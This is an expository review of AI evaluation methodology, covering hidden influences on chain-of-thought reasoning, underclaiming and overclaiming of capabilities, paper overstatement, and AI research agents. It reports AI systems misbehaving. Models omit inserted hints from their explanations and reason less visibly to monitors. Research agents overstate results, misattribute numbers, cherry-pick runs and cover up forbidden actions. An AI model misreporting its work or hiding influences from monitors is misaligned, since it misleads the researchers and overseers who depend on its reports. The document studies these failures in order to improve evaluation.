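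*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar gap between what caused models' answers and how the models explained them. Inserting text into the models' reasoning changed their answers, but when the text was obviously inappropriate, the models almost never mentioned it in their explanations. Qwen3-235B disclosed it most often, 17.9% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what a network computes. They took cases that failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also found that a hint can influence an answer through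 the reasoning even if it is never named there.

Their other argument is weaker. When they generated 16 explanations for each question, a small Gemma model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning one type of hint at least once. They take the improvement from generating more explanations as a sign that the explanations were incomplete. But if each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent explanations would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once. A user normally sees only one explanation. With the two less conspicuous types of hint, generating more explanations made little difference.

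Whether reasoning is incomplete or unfaithful affects what a researcher can claim. Reasoning that omits a hint may correctly describe other steps, so a low disclosure rate doesn't prove that the whole text is made up. However, someone checking whether a model cheated most needs to know about the omitted hint.

The problem may be growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

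### Prediction, planted answers and practical tasks

A good explanation should predict something the researchers did not use to find it. They can write down what they expect to happen when they change an untested component or use a new kind of input, and then run the experiment. For GPT-2's name task, an explanation fitted to sentences about shops should also predict the model's answers to sentences about schools. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating in advance which questions an explanation is meant to answer and how to measure its errors. Testing new predictions also limits the harm from non-identifiability, because explanations that agree on the old tests may disagree on a new one.

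Researchers can also test a method by building or training a network so that they know how part of it works, then giving it to someone who doesn't know and seeing whether the method finds the planted mechanism. The toy network is a very small example, and a search for directions that accepts any successful patch could return the wrong direction. Planted decoys are also useful, and Makelov and colleagues cite a study in which researchers built a circuit into a network to fool interpretability methods. A planted mechanism may be tidier than anything that training produces, so finding it is a minimum requirement.

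The most demanding comparison measures whether an explanation helps with a practical task more than a simple method does. For example, a company that wants to detect harmful requests could build one detector from a sparse autoencoder's features and another from a linear probe on the raw activations, with the same training data and effort for both. If the probe does as well on new requests, the features may still be real, but the result gives no reason to use them for this task.

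Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted that December by Nanda, Smith and other team members, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed measuring progress on tasks that researchers can test on current models.

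Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly sought a full account of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, and partly because it needs to investigate real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A full account has also proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are progressing faster, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

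Practical success doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because a detector can work by using a shortcut. An accurate explanation may also have no immediate use. Researchers still have good reasons to seek full mechanisms. A tool tuned on known kinds of misbehaviour may miss a new kind, and a partial account can't rule out a backup pathway that takes over when conditions change. Detailed knowledge also helps researchers check quicker methods. Makelov and colleagues had reason to distrust the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer because others had already worked out, component by component, the circuit that the model uses to complete those sentences. That circuit covers one narrow task in a small model from 2019, which suggests how much work a full account of a current model would take.

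## Failures that hide real competence

A model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. Concluding from one failure that the model lacks the ability is underclaiming, which takes as much care to avoid as an inflated score.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between a system's competence, which is what it knows, and its performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form but has made a slip. Someone who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks competence.

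Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains how psychologists distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to show it. Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or simply because they have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists showed them puppet shows. The babies stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface, because they had expected the floating objects to fall.

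The same approach can confirm an inability. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure even without the vocal obstacle strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

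Firestone recommends three adjustments for comparing people with machines, each based on experiments with image classifiers.

| Adjustment | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine a human limit | Researchers altered photographs to fool classifiers that saw them through a model of the retina | The changes fooled people too, who at a glance took an altered cat for a dog |
| Give people a machine's limit | People had to label meaningless patterns using only the classifier's labels | They agreed with the classifier more often than chance, for example on "crossword puzzle" |
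| Fit the task to each | Researchers chose small image fragments to suit the classifier, not people | Its accuracy dropped sharply below a certain fragment size, as people's does |

These checks did not account for one failure, in which nine classifiers performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and machines had the same two answers to choose from, and human limits could not explain why people did better. Firestone concludes that this difference was probably real, though it concerns one type of network from several years ago.

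Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model that could not answer a question about a character's false belief in the required format, but may still have shown the ability in the probabilities it gave to different endings. People in such experiments often get instructions and practice that the models do not. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that psychologists apply the distinction between competence and performance to both people's failures and their successes, whereas researchers who study language models apply it almost only to successes.

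A failure is still evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it. If it has the ability, it fails a certain test 40% of the time because of the format, and if it lacks it, it fails 95% of the time. After one failure, the chance that it has the ability is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%

A second failure in an unrelated format, with the same rates, lowers this to about 15%. We would learn less from repeating the first format, because the same obstacle could cause both failures.

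A model's defenders can also abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on some obstacle. They should have to name the obstacle and show that removing it helps. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites a similar standard from Harding and Sharadin, who define a model as having a capability if it would reliably succeed in appropriate conditions when it "tries".

### Bowman's warning

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that language researchers had begun to understate what their best systems could do, often in reaction to hype. His main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who added text to the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. The additions badly misled the models but did not fool people.

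| Model | Year | Score on SQuAD | Score with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In 2020, an award-winning paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although newer models had halved the error rate. The weakness remained, since XLNet still lost 20 points, but the old figures no longer showed how large it was.

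Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, from 2018. On one common-sense test, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Readers of this literature would have been comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

Tests built to defeat a model can also hide its competence. In adversarial collection, people write questions and keep only those that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the test however good it is, and similar models will probably do badly too. Where careful people disagree about the right answer, the same method could even produce a test on which a careful person scores 0%. We can learn almost nothing from such a score about how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

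Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that sees its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, so it may also ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for more capable systems if they misjudge current ones.

Someone deciding whether to use a system needs an accurate estimate of how well it works, and can't get one by averaging hype and exaggerated pessimism. This weakens the argument that pessimism is a useful counterweight to hype. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) calls underclaiming a reasonable word of caution, though it accepts that adversarial examples can overshadow acceptable results in ordinary use. A better defence of pessimism is that adversarial failures matter when someone has a reason to cause them, as when spammers write messages to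 defeat a spam filter.

Bowman agrees that hype is real and that careful analysis of older models takes time. He picked most of his examples by hand, so they show that underclaiming happens but not how often. In a later online discussion, he accepted that he had been too charitable about some authors' motives.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent dispute over a claimed inability began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper used four puzzles of increasing size to test models that reason at length before answering.

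| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue counters along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for three pairs |
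| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a program. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning" beyond a certain complexity.

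*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, made the most widely shared objections. Lawsen later said it was a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. Marcus used this to dismiss the comment in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, but some of its points are still correct.

The strongest objection concerns River Crossing. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet the Apple team tested larger numbers and counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper leaves these cases out and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution exists. The correction therefore removes some of the failures, but the models' performance still collapses.

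The objection about output limits holds only for the largest towers. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves needs

tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is about 2,600 for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. A model with 64,000 tokens therefore can't list the moves for 13 disks, and the revised paper stops at 12. But the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks, as Lawsen concedes in a corrected version. He suggests that models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer short. This can't explain mistakes near the start. With 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

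Lawsen also points out that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has only about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues replied that one model still collapsed at temperature zero. That rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the first error should have come at about the same point in both.

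Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for a statistical test. The models evidently knew the method, but they could have memorised the program, which is common in textbooks, and writing it doesn't require carrying out the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues defend testing without tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam that bans software. Lawrence Chan, who reproduced some of their results for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asked why anyone should judge a language model without the code tools that products such as ChatGPT include. Whether a test should allow tools depends on the claim it is meant to support. A test without tools can show how well a model carries out long procedures unaided, but not what a complete AI system can do.

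### Re-tests of the puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the need for a long answer. The model still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies working together in turns struggled from 4 disks and often moved back and forth without progress. Limited output space was therefore not the main cause, although a single mistake was still enough to fail, even in short steps.

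The River Crossing results changed much more. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That size of boat makes even large versions easy, because one pair can stay in it and ferry the others across a pair at a time. This never separates an actor from their agent, and takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three. The models in Apple's study failed the three-pair puzzle with a boat for two, but Gemini had little trouble with boats that size, so the failure doesn't extend to reasoning models in general.

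Models without tools still break down on sufficiently long exact computations, which is a narrower version of the Apple finding. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of two newer frontier models, Sol and Opus, on problems that require many dependent steps. Without tools, Sol solved 10 of 10 problems with 15 steps and Opus solved 6 of 10, but both collapsed on much longer problems, even though every request ran to completion. Letting them run code greatly reduced the collapse. Neither this study nor Apple's shows that models can't reason.

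### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it wins. When the organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. That summer, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) still described the games as easy for people but hard for "today's AI".

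| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet its official score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the source of the July figures, reports that the standard setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. When the researchers kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deletions, the score nearly tripled. ARC Prize verified the November scores, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart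 But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapted one. Someone who saw only the lowest score could have concluded that the model could not learn unfamiliar games.

The software around the model only preserved and summarised the model's own work and gave no guidance on how to play, so the 99.9% is good evidence that the model can learn these games if it keeps its memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead attributes the high score to that software. Both scores depend on the setup, but the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different developers under identical conditions, or for predicting how Astra would do with only the notes it chose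 to keep.

Better settings explain only part of the progress, since OpenAI's official score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September under the standard setup alone. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize does not regard this as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

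Comparisons with people also need care. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. Comparing a model with 100% would hold it to a standard that most people don't meet, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Average human scores also depend on the conditions of the study. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people on an earlier ARC test, notes that different pay, time pressure or participants could have changed its results.

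### Evidence for a claimed inability

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best models, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The later disputes suggest that reports should include other details as well.

| Check | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Test the newest models | Presenting an old weakness as a current one |
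| Try several prompts and tool settings | Mistaking a format or memory problem for a missing ability |
| Allow enough output and confirm that answers are complete | Counting a cut-off answer as faulty reasoning |
| Give people the same task under the same conditions | Demanding more of models than people achieve |
| Check that every item is solvable and that the scoring accepts right answers | Blaming the model for a faulty test |
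| Name the model, setup and date | Applying the result to later systems |

Whether a task can be solved is often the easiest thing to check. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark. For puzzles such as River Crossing, an ordinary search program could have found the impossible cases before any model was tested on them.

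Comparisons between models and people should match the tools as well as the instructions. In one experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, which the human testers could not do. The result is useful for judging how Astra performs with tools, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison with people.

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one can inflate the score, so a team should choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. It should also report how many prompts failed, because if only one wording in twenty works, the model has the ability but most users may never see it.

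Even a long run of failures leaves some doubt. If a model fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 11% for 25 attempts and 3% for 100. Suppose the arithmetic model fails 25 different ten-step problems. The team could write: "In December 2026, without a calculator and with room for 64,000 tokens, this model solved none of 25 ten-step problems." That would remain true after a better model appeared, whereas "language models cannot do ten-step arithmetic" might already be false.

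## What papers claim and what reviewers catch

A narrow result in a paper's results table can become a broad claim in its abstract. Suppose a team compares its new model with last year's on five datasets.

| Dataset | Last year's model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 85.0% | 84.6% | −0.4 |
| Algebra | 62.0% | 61.5% | −0.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 48.0% | 56.0% | +8.0 |
| Questions about tables | 71.0% | 70.8% | −0.2 |
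| Common sense | 79.0% | 79.1% | +0.1 |
| Mean | 69.0% | 70.4% | +1.4 |

The team then describes this result in four parts of the paper.

| Part of the paper | Wording | Change from the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Results | "Our model has a higher mean on five datasets" | None |
| Discussion | "Our model outperforms last year's across five datasets" | Hides the three datasets where it did worse |
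| Introduction | "Our model achieves state-of-the-art reasoning" | Implies a comparison with every other model, and treats five datasets as reasoning in general |
| Abstract | "We present a model with superior reasoning" | Drops the datasets, the rival model and the size of the gain |

Each step is small, so an author who compares each version only with the previous one may not notice the drift. Without the logic puzzles, last year's model would lead by 0.25 points, and Oh's breakdown point would reveal this weakness. The team could instead write a longer, less exciting version that the table supports: "Our model averaged 70.4% on five datasets, against 69.0% for last year's model. The gain came from logic puzzles, and our model did slightly worse on three of the other four datasets."

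### How often papers overstate

Oh searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, the share of abstracts containing one of these phrases ranged from 20% at ACL, a language processing conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. Across all six, it was 29% of about 20,600 papers, down from 33% in 2021.

These figures count mentions rather than verified claims. They would include an abstract with the phrase "state-of-the-art models fail this test" but might miss one claiming "the best performance to date". They also don't show how many of the claims were justified.

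James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, tried to measure overstatement directly. They took 872 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and scored them as follows:

1. Eight language models picked out the sentences in each abstract and introduction that stated the authors' own contributions. This gave 10,641 claims.
2. The models searched the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures that supported each claim.
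3. They scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), using only the paper.
4. They scored it again with each peer review of the paper as extra context.

Two researchers also rated 30 of the claims by hand. Their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One test kept the evidence fixed and changed the wording of the claim. The evidence showed that a language model's internal representations of sentences moved towards a central point during training. A version that said the team could "formally prove" this scored 0.85, because the paper contained observations but no proof. A version that said the observations "suggest" the movement was one of several processes scored 0.1. Across the dataset, higher-scoring claims used words such as "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly" more often, and words such as "show" and "demonstrate" slightly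 less often.

Seeing a review raised the average score by only 0.028. Low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall, which James and colleagues interpret as a sign that the reviews improved calibration. But scoring anything twice with a noisy method would produce the same pattern, because some of the lowest and highest first scores are flukes.

A small model trained to predict the scores did better than larger models without that training. This shows that the scores follow a learnable pattern, but it can't confirm that they are right, because the small model learned from the same eight language models' judgements.

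*RIGOURATE* doesn't report what share of claims are overstated, and its dataset would be a poor basis for such a figure because it includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. The method also takes each paper's evidence at face value, so an accurate description of a result inflated by leaked test data would still count as well stated. James and colleagues recommend treating a high overstatement score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

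### What a reviewer can check

| What the reviewer has | Faults this can expose |
|---|---|
| The paper alone | Claims broader than the results, missing baselines or intervals, numbers that cannot be right |
| The code, data and logs too | Leakage, bugs in scoring, numbers copied from the wrong run |
| Time and computing power for new experiments | Lucky runs, badly tuned baselines, gains that disappear on new data |

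Most reviewers work from the paper alone, but they can still spot an impossible number. Suppose a paper reports 55% on 30 problems, with one answer to each. Sixteen right answers would be 53.3% and seventeen would be 56.7%, so 55% is impossible. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks from psychology. GRIM finds averages that are impossible for the number of participants. Statcheck recalculates p-values, and it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers examined.

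Neither check would have caught the leakage in the four civil war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected, because the errors were in the code and data. Reviewers also have little time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. As submissions have multiplied, conferences have had to assign more papers to reviewers who are inexperienced or work on other topics.

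Reviewers often disagree about the same paper. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review a set of submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

Two committees can disagree on a quarter of papers and still each reject half of what the other accepts, because most papers are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250. Then each accepts 125 papers that the other rejects, which is half of the 250 it accepts. If both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 375. Reviewers therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but acceptance is weak evidence that a paper's claims are sound.

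Acceptance is even weaker evidence if we don't know how many papers a team submitted. Suppose an AI system writes papers that each have a 10% chance of acceptance. A developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and could announce that one without mentioning the rest.

Researchers often say that reviewers reward top scores, but the evidence is thin. Oh writes that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art and that authors who hedge are at a disadvantage, but doesn't measure either. The counts of abstracts can't show whether reviewers favor top scores because they leave out rejected papers. James and colleagues cite a study in which papers with promotional language in their abstracts received more citations, but citations reflect how readers respond after publication, not how reviewers do. A direct test would randomly assign each reviewer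 one of two versions of the same paper, one in which the method ranks first and one in which it ranks a close second.

### Checklists

Many conferences now have authors complete a checklist when they submit a paper. The best known, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, covers the details another team would need to repeat the work. A later set of recommendations, REFORMS, is for scientists in any field who use machine learning. Both follow the example of medicine, where the CONSORT checklist sets out what a clinical trial report should disclose.

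A checklist can remind an honest author to report the number of seeds, but it can't stop someone from ticking a box carelessly, so a reviewer still has to compare the answers with the paper. Oh adds that the current checklists focus on whether others can repeat an experiment, not on whether the comparison supports the claim. A team could share everything needed to reproduce the five-dataset table and still make an unsupported claim of "superior reasoning".

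Oh says that reporting standards improved medical practice, and James and colleagues say that checklists have improved machine learning research. Both may be right, but neither paper gives a measurement of the effect. Comparing papers from before and after a checklist wouldn't isolate its effect, since habits and software change over the same years. Most papers in Anand's audit still did not say whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, so checklists have not made such reporting universal.

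### When AI corrects the wording

Authors increasingly use AI to revise their papers before submission, which can weaken claims as well as strengthen them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. The models saw one paragraph at a time and had to revise it to hold up under peer review. Another model counted the added qualifications that had no basis in the original and recorded what happened to each of its claims.

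| | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words, in paragraphs analysing results | Authors' claims retracted, in all paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.4% |

The number of qualifications GPT-6 Astra added depended heavily on its instructions. It added almost none when asked only to polish the text, and the most when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A request for scientific accuracy that didn't mention review still produced about 80% as many qualifications as a request to make the text hold up under peer review. Any request to check the claims seems to have an effect, so the mention of review can't be the whole explanation.

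A model that sees one paragraph can't check whether the rest of the paper supports a claim, so two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 of the claims in Astra's rewrites. The automatic count had marked most of these claims as retracted, but the students agreed on only 18 retractions, so the 7.9% in the table may be too high. Both students considered 13 of the 18 retractions justified and one unnecessary. None of the 18 retracted claims was one that both students thought the paper supported.

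The added qualifications were less useful. The two students checked 60 of them and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong. A typical redundant one repeated a limit already stated in the paper. The qualifications came from three models, and Astra wrote more of them than the other two combined.

Repeated revision can make the problem worse. When GPT models reviewed a paragraph and revised it based on their own reviews, they retracted 11–25% of the authors' claims after one round, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. After three rounds, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length.

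### AI reviewers

Two AI reviewers gave higher scores to Astra's cautious rewrites. Rewrites meant to address reviewers' concerns scored 1.2 points higher on a 10-point scale than those that only polished the text. Sometimes a review criticized a rewrite as too cautious but still gave it a higher score.

To test whether the qualifications themselves had raised the scores, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only them. Overall scores fell by an average of 0.8 points across rewrites by four models. They fell more when the deletion removed more text, so lost content may explain part of the drop.

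People reacted differently. Four PhD students read 20 of Astra's paragraphs, each in either the polished or the cautious version. They found the cautious versions less confident and harder to read (5.1 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.8 for the polished versions). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether understanding suffered.

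Sounding less sure is an improvement if the original claim was too strong. The students also weren't deciding whether to accept a paper, so the study doesn't show that human reviewers would disagree with the AI ones. But it does show a risk that authors who use AI reviewers' scores to choose between drafts will fill their papers with caveats that tell readers nothing.

AI reviewers can also be far too lenient. In the 2025 study *BadScientist*, they often scored fabricated papers high enough for acceptance, even when they had raised concerns about the papers' integrity.

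### AI systems that do research

AI agents can now run experiments and write the paper about them, so the same system may produce a result, interpret it and choose the wording. In *K-Bench*, the test of agents on real scientific requests, the three AI judges reported overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, and all three reported it in 12.9% of runs. If they had applied the label independently and at random, all three would have reported it in at most 3.1% of runs. They were evidently responding to something in the work, though they often disagreed about individual cases.

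The rate ranged from 6% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest average score but a rate of 33%, so the rate did not simply follow overall quality. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges and favoured its own work in the overall scores, so its low rate needs confirmation from other judges. No person scored any of the runs.

Some overclaiming may begin before a paper is written. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the recorded results. On one task, agents reported improvements several times more often than improvements occurred. Rerunning the same settings changed the result more than most changes to the settings did. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 started from a gain that was not real. This resembles self-deception as defined for people, whether or not agents have beliefs.

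Agents can also report real numbers as if they came from a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine agents had written for a benchmark called Into the Unknown. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on research integrity. The judge's detailed verdicts suggest that these failures were milder than the fabrication commentators tended to describe. When the judge checked whether the code matched the paper, it found a mismatch 52% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge almost never found overt cheating, such as results typed directly into the code.

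The researchers then traced 211 reported results from 18 of the papers by hand. They found no proper support for 53, but 47 of those appeared somewhere in the agent's files as a different quantity. One paper presented a baseline's score as the new method's, and another presented a single run as an average over three. One number matched only a record of how many seconds a step had taken. The other six results were missing from the files, so the agents may have invented them, or may have calculated them and never saved them.

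In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe how agents in an evaluation called InnovationEval overstated their results without inventing anything. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and said little or nothing about the selection. Once the evaluator removed its effect, little of the improvement remained. A preregistered plan would have fixed in advance which runs counted.

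Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and could compare its approach with their own, which may have made them harsher.

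The researchers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented data. It started with ambitious claims, dropped them when small, weak tests failed, and then treated those failures as substantial findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed. The experiments were too limited to support that conclusion, which underclaims about the model.

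When AI reviewers criticised the soundness of the work, the agent mostly added caveats instead of running better experiments. The other human reviewer called the result "dense and heavily hedged". The agent also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer. That reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited the recommendation in its final reports. The agent's own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether the assistant could have recognised a good one.

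### Three remedies

The proposed remedies catch different faults, as the five-dataset example shows.

| Remedy | A fault it could find | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tying claims to logged runs | The 56.0% on logic puzzles came from another model's run | A scoring bug that inflated the logged result |
| Independent replication | The gain on logic puzzles does not recur | Accurate numbers described as "superior reasoning" |
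| Wording rules | The table does not support "superior reasoning" | A wrong number in the table |

The first remedy can be partly automatic. Looking for a reported number anywhere in an agent's files is nearly useless, because misattributed numbers are there too. In the tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this simple search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the files:

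score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the claim)

If the claim has nine distinct words around it, the file entry has five, and four appear in both, the score is 4/√(10 × 9), or about 0.42. The program accepts scores of 0.12 or more. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 instead of 0.4583, and certifies the claim only if the real value scores higher than all of them.

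People checked 85 of the program's certifications and agreed with 78. Because the program is cautious, it certified only a little over a third of the numbers that people could trace. Most of the numbers it rejected were traceable, so treating a rejection as evidence of misconduct would usually be unfair. A language model given the same evidence found almost all the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the program. On a set of claims that had not been used to tune the program, the two were right in 51 of the 52 cases where they agreed.

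This method works for AI agents because the benchmark kept every file they produced. To use it, human teams would have to start saving and sharing their logs. Even then, a certified number may come from a badly designed experiment.

Replication is the most demanding remedy and catches the most serious faults. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the civil war predictions by rerunning other people's work, and McGreivy and Hakim did the same to show how much weak baselines had exaggerated the benefits of machine learning in physics. Replication can take as much work as the original study, so conferences can't require it for every paper. They could require it only for results that many others plan to build on.

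Wording rules take the least work, since they need no new experiments. Oh proposes that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and report how many datasets the method came first on. Reviewers would compare the wording with the reported statistics, and conferences would put this in their instructions. Oh argues that conferences have to act because an author who is alone in using cautious wording loses out to those who make bolder claims.

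Nobody has yet shown that such a rule would work, and Oh admits that readers may take "ranks first" to mean the same as "state of the art". The experiments on defensive writing suggest that authors would satisfy the rule with general caveats. A better rule would require authors to state the specific limits they found, such as "the gain came from one of five datasets", rather than "these results may not generalise", which could appear in any paper.
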